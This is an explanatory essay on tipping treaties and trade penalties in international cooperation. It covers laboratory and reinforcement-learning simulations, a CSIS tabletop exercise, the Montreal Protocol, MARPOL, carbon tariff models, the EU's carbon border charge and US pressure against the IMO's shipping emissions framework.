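As in Bologna, sanctions made the players poorer on average, with expected payoffs of 247 tokens instead of 264. Groups without sanctions paid in about 62% of the safe amount on average, somewhat below the most profitable level of 69%, and groups with sanctions paid in about 80%, somewhat above it. Before the cost of sanctions, a group at either average would expect about 272 to 274 tokens per player, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from the sanctions themselves. Sanctions did make the players safer, and people who dislike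 risk might consider that worth the lower payoff.

Grimalda and colleagues add that sanctions might have been beneficial in a longer game, because earlier experiments had found that players need time to learn that others are willing to punish. That didn't happen within 30 rounds in the Bologna experiment, but every group there faced fixed fines and had an explicit option to retaliate.

Neither experiment involved governments. Grimalda said in the same interview that leaders' decisions often don't reflect what their citizens want, and that leaders probably distrust one another more than ordinary people do.

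### Simulations with AI agents

Some researchers have replaced the students with computer programs that learn by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation in which each program, or agent, runs a fictional region of the world. At each step, typically five years, each agent decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to set. The designers then invited other teams to devise rules for negotiating between the regions.

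A competition entry, *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), proposed a "Basic Club" based on climate clubs and the European Union's carbon border tariff. Regions join clubs with different levels of emission cuts, and each club must put a minimum tariff on regions that cut less than its members. In the entry's example, a club at level 9 charges a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3. The proposal also caps the tariffs that a less ambitious club can put on a more ambitious region, which limits retaliation. Because the tariff depends on how much a region cuts, a region can reduce its penalty without meeting the standard of the most ambitious club, whereas players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments were either in or out.

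In a later version of the RICE-N paper, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that the Basic Club significantly reduced warming and slightly lowered production. But a rule under which regions negotiated in pairs also reduced warming significantly, so the threat of tariffs may not have been essential.

Agreements in RICE-N can also be unusually reliable. The software can remove the options that an agreement forbids, so a region that has promised to cut emissions by 20% can't cut them by less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic than letting regions observe violations and learn to punish them.

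A newer simulation shows why it matters who is penalized. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) had four identical agents propose and accept agreements with one another every year for 70 simulated years. An agent that broke an agreement was penalized, but one that never signed was not. With a low penalty, agents violated between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments, and with a medium penalty they violated none. With a high penalty, they agreed to less effort, averaging at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium penalty.

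A tipping treaty works in the opposite way, because a harsher penalty for staying out makes signing more attractive. A harsher penalty for breaking promises makes signing riskier, so a treaty that uses both penalties has to make sure that this risk doesn't cancel out the incentive to sign.

The evidence that high penalties backfire is weak. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues ran each version only three times. The agents promised less under the high penalty but did not clearly do less, since peak warming was almost the same under all three penalties, at 1.47 to 1.48 degrees, compared with 1.54 to 1.56 without a penalty.

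Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning methods are sensitive to their settings and can arrive at poor strategies with no sign of failure. The agents also learn by playing the same game repeatedly, whereas a government deciding whether to join a treaty before others do has no such practice. Its uncertainty about what others will do is the main reason a tipping treaty might fail.

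### A tabletop exercise with a G7-led club

In July 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, had 25 climate and trade experts play the part of governments for a day. CSIS's *Power and Planet* describes the game, which covered the years 2027 to 2032 in three rounds. Eleven players formed a "G7+" team representing the European Union, Australia, South Korea and every G7 country except Italy. Nine represented emerging markets such as India, Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, and five represented different parts of the Chinese government.

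The organizers told the G7+ team to set up a climate club in the first round. Its members agreed to aim for a carbon-free economy by 2050 and not to use climate-related border measures against one another. But they couldn't agree on a common penalty for outsiders, so each kept its own carbon tariff or similar measure. The EU and US players disagreed so sharply over how to design these measures that the club almost failed to form.

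China's team criticized the plan as vague and protectionist but didn't retaliate at first. It offered other countries a rival partnership with technology sharing and free trade in green goods, but no country joined. It also pursued a case against US carbon tariffs at the World Trade Organization, with support from India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It didn't ban exports of technology for processing critical minerals until the last round. Its players thought China's economic difficulties would make a large trade war impossible to sustain.

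This was much milder than the retaliation in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, where every outsider immediately starts a trade war with every member. If real governments were as cautious, the tipping point would be lower than the model predicts. But outsiders also responded in ways the model leaves out. Oil exporters flooded the market to slow the switch to electric vehicles. Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa formed an organization of mineral exporters, and two club members, Australia and Canada, then joined it.

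The club never came close to tipping. Mexico and Turkey, which trade heavily with existing members, joined to get access to the club's market for green goods. Both bargained for special terms, including the right to sell goods that Chinese companies made on their territory. Mexico later left because of inflation and declining economic opportunities. India, Brazil and Indonesia stayed out. The G7+ team was so busy with internal disputes that it never directly asked India to join.

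One run of such a game can't show whether a climate club would work. The organizers ran no comparison game without a club, or with a common tariff, and they had decided in advance that a club would exist. They also changed the scenario during the game, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the World Trade Organization's appeals body would start working again. After the club formed, they lowered the G7+ team's scores for its economy and domestic political support and raised its score for emissions. Those changes reflect the organizers' judgment of what a club would do.

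CSIS acknowledges that time pressure and the scoring may have distorted the players' choices, and that players could too easily ignore political limits, for instance by promising unrealistic amounts of money. China's retaliation in the final round may be one such distortion, since the players didn't have to face the consequences. The published list of participants, which is incomplete, names no one from the Chinese government, so China's restraint in the game is better evidence of what outside experts expect from Beijing than of what Beijing would do.

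The exercise is more useful for finding problems that don't appear in a payoff table. Students in the laboratory could read the penalty for staying out from a table, whereas the outsiders in the CSIS game spent much of the first round trying to learn the club's terms. They also had no economic model for estimating the cost of joining. The participant playing Mexico decided to leave based only on intuition and the organizers' answers.

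## The ozone and oil tanker treaties

Barrett and Dannenberg see two existing treaties as real tipping games. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, sets standards for oil tankers. They compare the Montreal Protocol to the B-10 treatment, in which over half the groups chose the tipping game immediately, and MARPOL to B-8, in which every group delayed choosing it. Nearly all countries have joined the Montreal Protocol, and nearly all tankers comply with MARPOL. It is less clear how much of this success is due to the restrictions on outsiders.

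### How the ozone treaty treats outsiders

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronic circuits, and halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. In 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got an extra ten years.

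Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. The table is based on *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

| Goods | Restriction on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Import ban from 1990, export ban from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols | Import ban by 1993 |
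| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Possible import ban, which the parties decided against in 1993 |

A country that had not joined the treaty was exempt from the trade restrictions if it could show that it was keeping to the treaty's limits. The restrictions therefore penalized countries for failing to contribute, as in the 2022 experiment, rather than for failing to sign.

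The treaty also gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so CFCs sold abroad did not count toward the consumption limit. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties.

As in the model, the penalty for staying out grew with membership. When the treaty had few members, outsiders could still trade CFCs and refrigerators with many other countries. Each new member shrank that market, an effect the OECD calls an "accelerator factor". Barrett and Dannenberg describe a similar effect with substitutes. Exporters want to make substitutes once enough countries limit their use of CFCs, and importers want to give up CFCs once enough exporters make the substitutes.

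These restrictions were much narrower than Nordhaus's uniform tariff on all imports, so an outsider's losses depended on whether it made or used the restricted goods. There is no sign of the retaliation that raises the tipping point in Barrett and Dannenberg's model. The OECD found that the treaty had caused no trade disputes by 1997, even in its early years, when it had fewer members.

### The order in which countries joined

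The Montreal Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The second condition was harder to meet. Among twenty large consumers listed by the OECD, the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for 73% of consumption in 1986, and China and India for 4%. The treaty therefore needed ratification by most of the large rich consumers but not by any large developing country.

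In their later paper, Barrett and Dannenberg write that the treaty's minimum participation level was set with reference to the tipping point. If it had matched the tipping point, the remaining countries should have wanted to join as soon as the treaty was in force. But according to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in June 1990. So the threshold was probably too low to tip poorer countries into joining, at least while the trade restrictions were still being phased in.

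India and China had said they would join only if they received enough financial help. In London, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for the accession of India and China. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992.

By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside it together had about 120 million people, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the substances it controls. Membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, and IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now lists 198 parties.

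For developing countries, however, the first obligation was to freeze consumption of the main CFCs in 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India. A developing country that joined in 1992 escaped the trade restrictions and gained access to the fund years before it had to limit its consumption, a much better deal than players in the experiments got for contributing.

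### Whether one ratification led to another

If the treaty was a tipping game, each ratification should have made joining more attractive to the countries still outside. But countries might also have joined one after another simply because each found membership more worthwhile as time passed. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to try to measure how much countries influenced one another.

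Wagner's model is a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. If governments ignored one another, each would join once its own benefit was large enough. If existing members make joining more attractive, countries ratify sooner than that, and their decisions are strategic complements. If existing members make free riding easier, countries ratify later, and their decisions are strategic substitutes. He estimated the direction and size of this effect, then used the model to simulate what might have produced it. He applied the same method to European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

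He found that countries' decisions to adopt the Montreal Protocol were strategic complements. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty, because of the trade restriction.

This is the most direct evidence that the theory works outside the laboratory, but each country ratified only once, and a cluster of ratifications could mean either that countries influenced one another or that they all responded to the same event, such as the creation of the fund. The model can separate these explanations only with assumptions about how each country's own benefit changed over time.

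The other limit is that strategic complements alone don't create a tipping game. In the five-country example, a penalty below 0.75 per member makes staying out less attractive with each new member, but never makes joining worthwhile.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) came to a different conclusion in an earlier study, *Why Cooperate*. They tested whether countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on one another, and found little evidence that countries were influenced by their largest trading partners. They also rejected free riding as a motive for staying out, and concluded that most nations acted without regard for what others did.

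The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A yes-or-no measure of ratification omits much of the information in the order of joining, where tipping should be visible. A country's largest trading partners also may not have been the ones that sold it CFCs or bought its refrigerators. Still, if the trade ban had been the main reason for joining, one would expect some sign of it in the behavior of trading partners. The disagreement is therefore a reason for caution about Wagner's result.

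The treaty's later amendments provide another test, because countries must ratify each one separately. A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment added. By 1997, 116 countries had ratified the London amendment of 1990, but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. The only trade ban in force under the Copenhagen amendment covered a group of chemicals with no identified uses, so a country that stayed out lost almost no trade. The slow uptake fits the theory, though countries also had two fewer years to ratify the Copenhagen amendment.

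Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified the amendments faster when they had liberalized trade. This fits with trade linkage, but governments that open their markets may be more willing to sign treaties in general.

The Montreal Protocol may be unusual among environmental treaties. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* covers 2,097 agreements and finds that provisions restricting trade did not generally favor trade among members over trade with outsiders, while provisions liberalizing trade did. This is only indirect evidence about tipping, because the study measured trade flows, not membership, and a trade threat that persuades every country to join leaves no outsiders whose trade could fall.

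### Substitutes, payments and national benefits

The low cost of giving up CFCs may explain why countries joined the treaty, but American industries that used CFCs uniformly argued beforehand that no economically viable alternatives existed. DuPont, the largest American producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. Companies later found substitutes faster and at lower cost than expected, and some, especially in electronics, saved money by switching.

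*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* provides evidence that the treaty supplied those incentives. It compares research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules with similar uses but no connection to the ozone layer. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%.

So cheap substitutes can't be the main reason governments signed in 1987, though they may well explain why later members found it easier to join and why the parties kept bringing their deadlines forward. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the trade ban, because the required cuts would have created a market for substitutes even if members had kept trading freely with outsiders.

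Payments are a stronger rival explanation, since so many developing countries joined after the parties agreed to create the fund. But the London meeting also tightened the trade ban. Under the original treaty, only developing countries were forbidden to export CFCs to non-parties, so a non-party could have kept buying them from Europe or the United States. The London amendment extended the export ban to all parties. The new members therefore joined after both the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out had increased, and the timing can't show which mattered more.

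The OECD thinks the trade ban and the fund worked together. India and China had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, so the ban was not enough to bring them in, and the fund was crucial. Once they had joined, the market outside the treaty was so small that almost every other country did better inside. This account fits the model if countries differ in how much they depend on trade with members, because a ban puts little pressure on a country that can do without that trade.

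*Who will win the ozone game*, a theoretical analysis, also derives conditions under which payments and sanctions can keep cooperation stable. It argues that developing countries could have bargained for more money than they got.

A third possibility is that protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile for some countries whatever the others did. If a contribution in the five-country example returned more to the contributor than it cost, countries would have reason to contribute without a penalty. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. American industries used about a third of all CFCs in 1987, so American cuts would have noticeably affected the ozone layer even if no other country had joined.

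Dutch and American researchers estimated that without any controls, the United States would have about 6,500 more cases of skin cancer per million people in 2100 than under the treaty as amended in Copenhagen. The rate in the 1990s was about 2,000 per million. But this estimate compares worldwide controls with none, so it doesn't measure what any one country would gain by acting alone. A country that used 1% of the world's CFCs would have gained very little from its own cuts. The benefits a country gets from its own cuts can explain why the rich producers went first, but not why more than a hundred small consumers followed them.

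South Korea is the best case for separating the effect of the trade ban from the effects of cheap substitutes and payments. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of adapting far above what it could expect from the fund, so neither substitutes nor payments gave it a clear reason to join. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

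The threat to ban trade in electronics made with CFCs was weaker than it looked. Manufacturers used CFCs mainly to clean the circuits, so customs officers could not have detected them in the finished product. In 1993 the parties' experts concluded that a ban would cost much more to enforce than it was worth, and the parties dropped the idea. South Korea had joined the year before. It seems to have responded partly to a penalty that the members could not have carried out, and such a threat might not work on a government with better information.

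South Korea also had other reasons to join. Multinational companies had made clear they were moving away from CFCs, so its exporters might have had to switch anyway. Similarly, China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more.

The trade ban probably helped make membership universal, but it wasn't the only cause. The largest producers had enough at stake to start the treaty without being threatened, and India and China had to be paid to join. The ban most convincingly explains why countries like South Korea joined, since they sold a lot to the members and could expect little from the fund.

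The threat of trade restrictions was less useful against members that broke their promises. Barrett had argued that a threat strong enough to keep countries from leaving a treaty should also deter lesser breaches. But when Russia failed to meet its obligations in 1996, the other parties responded mainly by recommending financial help. In 1997, they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system. They did agree to stop members that were still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting recycled supplies of it, since newly made CFCs were often passed off as recycled. By then, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year.

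### How ports changed the incentives for tankers

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker takes on seawater as ballast to keep it stable on the way back. Older tankers carried this water in their cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and crews flushed the mixture into the sea before loading again. This used to cause most oil pollution in the oceans. MARPOL requires tankers to keep ballast water and oil physically separate.

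Countries can enforce the rule that oil tankers must have separate tanks by closing their ports to tankers without them. Suppose a tanker earns 1 a year from each of ten ports, and separate tanks cost its owner 4 a year. If three ports turn away tankers without separate tanks, an owner who doesn't install them loses 3 a year, which is less than they cost. If five ports do, the owner loses 5 a year, so installing the tanks saves money.

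Ports face a similar choice. When few tankers meet the standard, a country that turns away the rest may have trouble getting oil. When most tankers meet it, the country can protect its coast with little risk to its oil supply. So there are two equilibria, one in which owners keep their old ships because most ports accept them, and one in which ports turn old ships away because there are plenty of new ones. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to strong network effects in shipping, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable as more ships and ports adopt it.

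A port ban avoids some of the weaknesses of a tariff. The threat is credible because the country that imposes the ban keeps polluting ships away from its coast and can still buy the same oil if it arrives in a tanker with the required tanks. The ban also applies to individual ships, so an owner can avoid it by installing the tanks even if the country where the ship is registered refuses to join the treaty.

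Like the ozone treaty, MARPOL had an entry-into-force threshold that took size into account. It needed at least fifteen countries that together had at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. This helped assure owners and ports that many others would adopt the standard too.

### Fifty years of discharge limits

Before MARPOL, governments tried to limit how much oil ships could discharge. A 1954 treaty, for example, restricted oily discharges near coasts. Barrett and Dannenberg write that negotiators kept to this approach for more than fifty years and "very reluctantly" adopted equipment standards only in the 1970s.

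There were good reasons to prefer discharge limits. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whom Barrett and Dannenberg quote, described the limits as "cheaper, more economically efficient" and, in theory, a good idea. Limits let each owner look for the cheapest way to pollute less, whereas separate tanks were expensive to build and left less room for cargo. But it was hard to catch a ship discharging oil at sea, while an inspector could check its tanks in any port.

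Similarly, in B-8 the tipping game cost contributors extra, and groups chose it only after disappointing results in the voluntary game, if they chose it at all.

But this is only an analogy. Discharge limits failed because governments often couldn't tell who was complying, whereas cooperation in the laboratory collapsed even though everyone could see who had contributed after every round. Separate tanks solved the compliance problem as well as changing the incentives, so MARPOL might have outperformed discharge limits even without a tipping point.

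The students also saw both games from the start, with every payoff in a table. The treaty negotiators had to devise the equipment standard, estimate its cost and persuade countries with very different interests, some with long coastlines to protect and others with large tanker fleets. That work may explain some of the fifty years, rather than a mistaken attachment to discharge limits.

The pressure for change in the 1970s came partly from disappointment, but also from public anger over several large oil spills and from a US threat to impose its own equipment rules on tankers entering its ports. A port state of that size can bring a treaty much of the way to its tipping point by itself, which no single player in the experiment could do.

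The comparison between the ozone treaty and B-10 is also loose. Barrett and Dannenberg write that the ozone treaty's negotiators chose the tipping approach "right from the start". That is true of the first treaty with binding limits, but governments had begun negotiating in 1981 and in 1985 signed a convention that committed them mainly to research and exchanging information. Nine of the twenty B-10 groups also started with the voluntary game, so the treatment is compatible with either a quick start or a short delay.

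Barrett and Dannenberg contrast both treaties with the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade penalty. The United States refused to ratify it, Canada withdrew, and Japan stayed out of the second phase. A trade penalty might have persuaded some of them to take part. But fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs or a tanker's ballast system, so the penalty would have had to outweigh a much larger gain from free riding.

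## Carbon tariffs, retaliation and the size of the penalty

Barrett and Dannenberg chose the payoffs in their experiments, so the experiments can't show whether real trade penalties are large enough to create a tipping game. Several economists have tried to answer that question for climate change, using models based on trade and emissions data. They find that tariffs of a few percent could hold together a worldwide agreement on a moderate carbon price, but such an agreement is much harder to start if outsiders retaliate.

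### How large the tariff would have to be

Nordhaus tested his climate club in a model of fifteen regions using 2011 data. He combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10%, and calculated which regions would join in each case, assuming that regions outside the club could not retaliate. He set the carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, so a club of all fifteen regions would cut emissions by the efficient amount.

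Without a tariff, no region joined the club. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club achieved little except with the highest tariffs. With medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower world average carbon price than the $50 target, because so few regions joined.

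The high price fails because it makes free riding more profitable without increasing the penalty. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own when the efficient price is $25, and $10 when it is $100. In Nordhaus's model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the carbon price, so quadrupling the price makes free riding sixteen times as profitable. In the five-country example, the gain from free riding would rise from 3 to 48, while the penalty stayed at 1 or 2 per member.

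Nordhaus uses the United States to illustrate the decision to join the club. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars a year. They are based on a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4% and a club that already includes all other high-income countries.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from reduced climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 |
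| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Tariffs turn the United States' $8.2 billion gain from staying outside the club into a $44.1 billion gain from joining. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by putting tariffs on the remaining outsiders, a figure that assumes they don't respond. Without that gain, the $15.6 billion it saves by avoiding the club's tariffs would still outweigh the gain from free riding, but by much less.

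Regions that emit a lot of carbon per dollar of output were the least willing to join the club. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff and Canada in 88%. South Africa and Eurasia were also the only regions that lost from the club in several cases, since they had to choose between expensive emission cuts and tariffs on their exports.

### What retaliation changes

In *Boon or Bane?* (2017), a draft of an article they published in 2021, Hagen and Schneider used the same fifteen regions and the same four estimates of climate damage. But they calculated the effects of tariffs in a full model of world trade and let outsiders retaliate with a tariff at the same rate. They then checked all 32,767 possible coalitions to see whether any member would gain by leaving or any outsider by joining.

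In this model, coalition members charge a carbon price equal to the total damage a ton of emissions does to them. A coalition of all fifteen regions therefore charges the same price as Nordhaus's full club, and a smaller coalition charges less. The next table shows the lowest tariff, in steps of one percentage point, that can sustain a full coalition.

| Carbon price with all regions in | Tariff needed without retaliation | Tariff needed with retaliation | Cut in global emissions |
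|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% | 6.8% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% | 11.6% |
| $50 | 5% | 6% | 18.0% |
| $100 | 10% | More than 10% | 25.8% |

Retaliation hardly changes the tariff needed to keep a full coalition together, because a region that left would face tariffs from the other fourteen, and its own tariffs would make up for only part of the loss. But whenever outsiders could retaliate, there was also a second equilibrium in which no region cooperated. So with realistic trade data and a high enough tariff, linkage with retaliation produces a tipping game, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's model.

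Retaliation also makes it costly to be the club's first member. With a 2% tariff and a carbon price of $25, Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from being the only member. In Hagen and Schneider's model with retaliation, the United States would lose about $10 billion as the only member, and China would lose about $30 billion.

A simpler version of their model, with N identical countries, shows where the danger lies. Suppose a country gains g by putting a tariff on one partner and loses h when one partner puts a tariff on it. Compared with having no tariffs at all, tariffs and retaliation change a member's incentive to stay in a coalition of k countries by

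(h − g)(2k − N − 1).

If a tariff hurts the target more than it helps the country imposing it, tariffs strengthen a coalition of k countries out of N only when k is greater than (N + 1)/2. With fifteen countries, tariffs would strengthen a coalition of nine or more and weaken one of seven or fewer. Joining may become worthwhile only in a coalition larger than the size at which tariffs start to help. Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping point with retaliation is likewise always more than half the number of other countries.

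In the version with real regions, Hagen and Schneider put the threshold well above half of world GDP. Coalitions that formed without tariffs were mostly too small to reach it. At a carbon price of $50, the stable coalition had 32% of world GDP and cut emissions by less than 1%. If it introduced tariffs and the others retaliated, it would break up. Tariffs could help an existing coalition grow only at a carbon price of $12.50, or at $25 with a tariff above 7%.

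Even a stable coalition can leave the world worse off. With climate damage of $50 a ton, a 2% tariff and retaliation, the largest stable coalition reduced emissions by 5.8%, but its total cost exceeded the climate benefit by 0.02% of world GDP. Similarly, the laboratory groups that moved to the linked game in Unilateral-Low contributed more but earned less.

Hagen and Schneider add in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of their published article, that a club could not use sanctions successfully without both Europe and the United States. Their draft also cites Böhringer and Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would not force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because the country has too much power in world markets.

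### Which founding members are enough

A club that needs more than half the world economy to start seems unattainable. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic, although they also let outsiders retaliate with trade taxes. In their model, a group of founders commits to the club first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Each member sets the trade taxes on outsiders that best serve its own interests, rather than charging a uniform tariff.

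Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join a climate club. With the European Union and the United States as founders, that price was $53 a ton, which cut global emissions by 18.6%. Adding China as a founder raised the price to $89 and the reduction to 28%, which is 68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. A club founded by the European Union alone could achieve 33% of the ideal tax's reduction. Every country joins in all three cases by design, so the founders' market power determines how ambitious the club can be.

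The founders' commitment probably explains much of the difference from Hagen and Schneider, whose coalitions had to hold together even when members were tempted to leave. In the 2022 experiment, players who committed under Multilateral gave the others the same kind of assurance. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's tariffs may also harm outsiders more than a uniform tariff at a fixed rate.

Their way of finding the outcome partly answers Barrett and Dannenberg's objection to Nordhaus's algorithm. It resembles ruling out, step by step, the choices a country would never make, whatever the undecided countries did. Some countries would join the founders even if they expected nobody else to, and their membership then makes joining the better choice for others, so no country has to join merely hoping that others will follow. But the calculation starts with the founders (the European Union, the United States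 and China) already in place, and bringing them together may be the hardest part.

The three models also give different estimates of how much a carbon price would cut emissions. A full club with a price of $100 would cut them by 72% in Nordhaus's model but by only 26% in Hagen and Schneider's, which is close to Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's 28% at $89. The baselines differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain the gap. Estimates of the tariff a club would need are therefore rough, especially for high carbon prices.

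### The European Union's carbon border charge

No group of countries has tried a uniform tariff on climate free riders. The closest policy in force is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen have had to report the emissions from making these goods since October 2023, and have owed a charge on those emissions since the start of 2026. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034.

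The charge is meant to match the carbon price that producers in the EU pay. Suppose that price is €80 a ton and a foreign factory emits two tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per ton of steel. If the factory has paid a carbon price of €30 a ton at home, the importer owes only €100.

The EU's charge, unlike a tipping treaty's penalty, depends on the emissions from making particular goods. A country that sells little steel or cement to Europe loses little, however much it pollutes. Nordhaus rejected such charges for this reason, pointing out that the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power plants. A clean factory also pays less than a dirty one, even if its government has no climate policy. The penalty for staying out doesn't grow when another country adopts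 a carbon price, unless that country also adds a border charge.

Still, the charge rewards governments that act. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Help Combat Climate Change?* (Econofact, 2024) describes it as part carbon tax on imports and part club penalty, because exporters can avoid it if their own country does enough to reduce emissions. A government that prices carbon also keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. But a national carbon price would normally also apply to goods sold at home, so the government must weigh the revenue from a few export industries against costs for many other firms.

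A study led by Timothé Beaufils of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated how many countries would adopt their own carbon price rather than pay the EU's carbon tariff. Crisis Response Journal's *The ripple effect of Europe's carbon price* (2026) describes the model, which covers 43 countries, assumes an EU carbon price of $100 a ton and does not allow retaliation. In the model, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan chose to price carbon, which raised the reduction in global emissions from 399 million to 691 million tons a year. China would do so only if the price were below $20.

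These model predictions don't show that the charge changed any government's policy. South Korea, for instance, opened its emissions trading system in 2015, years before the EU proposed the charge. The most direct evidence of such an effect is Beaufils's remark that Brazil and Turkey are already responding with carbon prices of their own. This is plausible, particularly for Turkey, which sends much of its steel to Europe. But Turkey also has a customs union with the EU and other reasons to align its rules. The first year of payments isn't over, so it is too early to tell how much governments will do to avoid them.

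Other models suggest that charges on imports achieve little unless they change governments' domestic policies. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to countries' own carbon taxes would cut global emissions by only another 1.3%. Border taxes cover only traded goods, and if they are based on an industry's average emissions, they give a single foreign firm no reason to cut its own.

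The Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* reports a similar result for a club of rich countries with EU-style border charges and a carbon price that rises to $120. The club would cut global emissions by less than 1.5% by 2040. With China and India as members, the cut would be 13.5%, but China would lose 1.4% of its GDP and the EU only 0.04%. The researchers therefore recommend compensation or lower carbon prices for some members, much as the ozone treaty's parties paid India and China to join.

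### When a powerful outsider penalizes supporters

In the models, outsiders retaliate with tariffs after a club has penalized them. A powerful country can also threaten others before an agreement exists, as the United States did in 2025 over a plan to charge ships for their emissions.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft of this plan, the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025. It would amend MARPOL, the convention that contains the tanker standard. Ships would have to use fuels with steadily lower emissions, and those that missed their targets would have to buy "remedial units". The money would go towards rewarding ships that use very clean fuels and helping developing countries. The framework had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out, so it was not a tipping treaty in the full sense.

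IMO member states met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. A week before the vote, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation said in a joint statement that they were considering visa restrictions, extra port fees, sanctions on officials and other penalties for countries that supported it. At the meeting, Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on the proposal. According to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025), the delay won by 57 votes to 49, and the IMO adjourned the session for a year.

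In the five-country example, suppose the penalty for staying out is 2 for each country that has joined, and a sixth country that will never join retaliates by taking 2 from every country that does. The tipping point rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the sixth country takes more than 5, staying out is better even when the other four have all joined, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to join.

Unlike retaliation in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, this penalty would continue even after all five countries had joined. The sixth country loses nothing if its threat deters the others from joining. But if many join anyway, it has to restrict trade with all of them, and may lose more than it is willing to accept. Countries are therefore safer joining in a large group than alone.

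The US threat also undermined the protection that an entry-into-force threshold gives early signatories. It targeted countries that merely supported the framework, so they could have suffered the penalty even if the agreement never took effect.

It's impossible to tell from the vote alone how many governments gave in to this pressure, because some oil producers opposed the framework for their own reasons and a country could vote for a delay without rejecting the plan. After the next round of talks in spring 2026, observers told Dialogue Earth (*Global green shipping deal still on course say advocates*) that slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted to keep the framework as the basis for negotiations. But adoption requires a two-thirds majority, so opponents needed only a little more than a third of the votes to block it.

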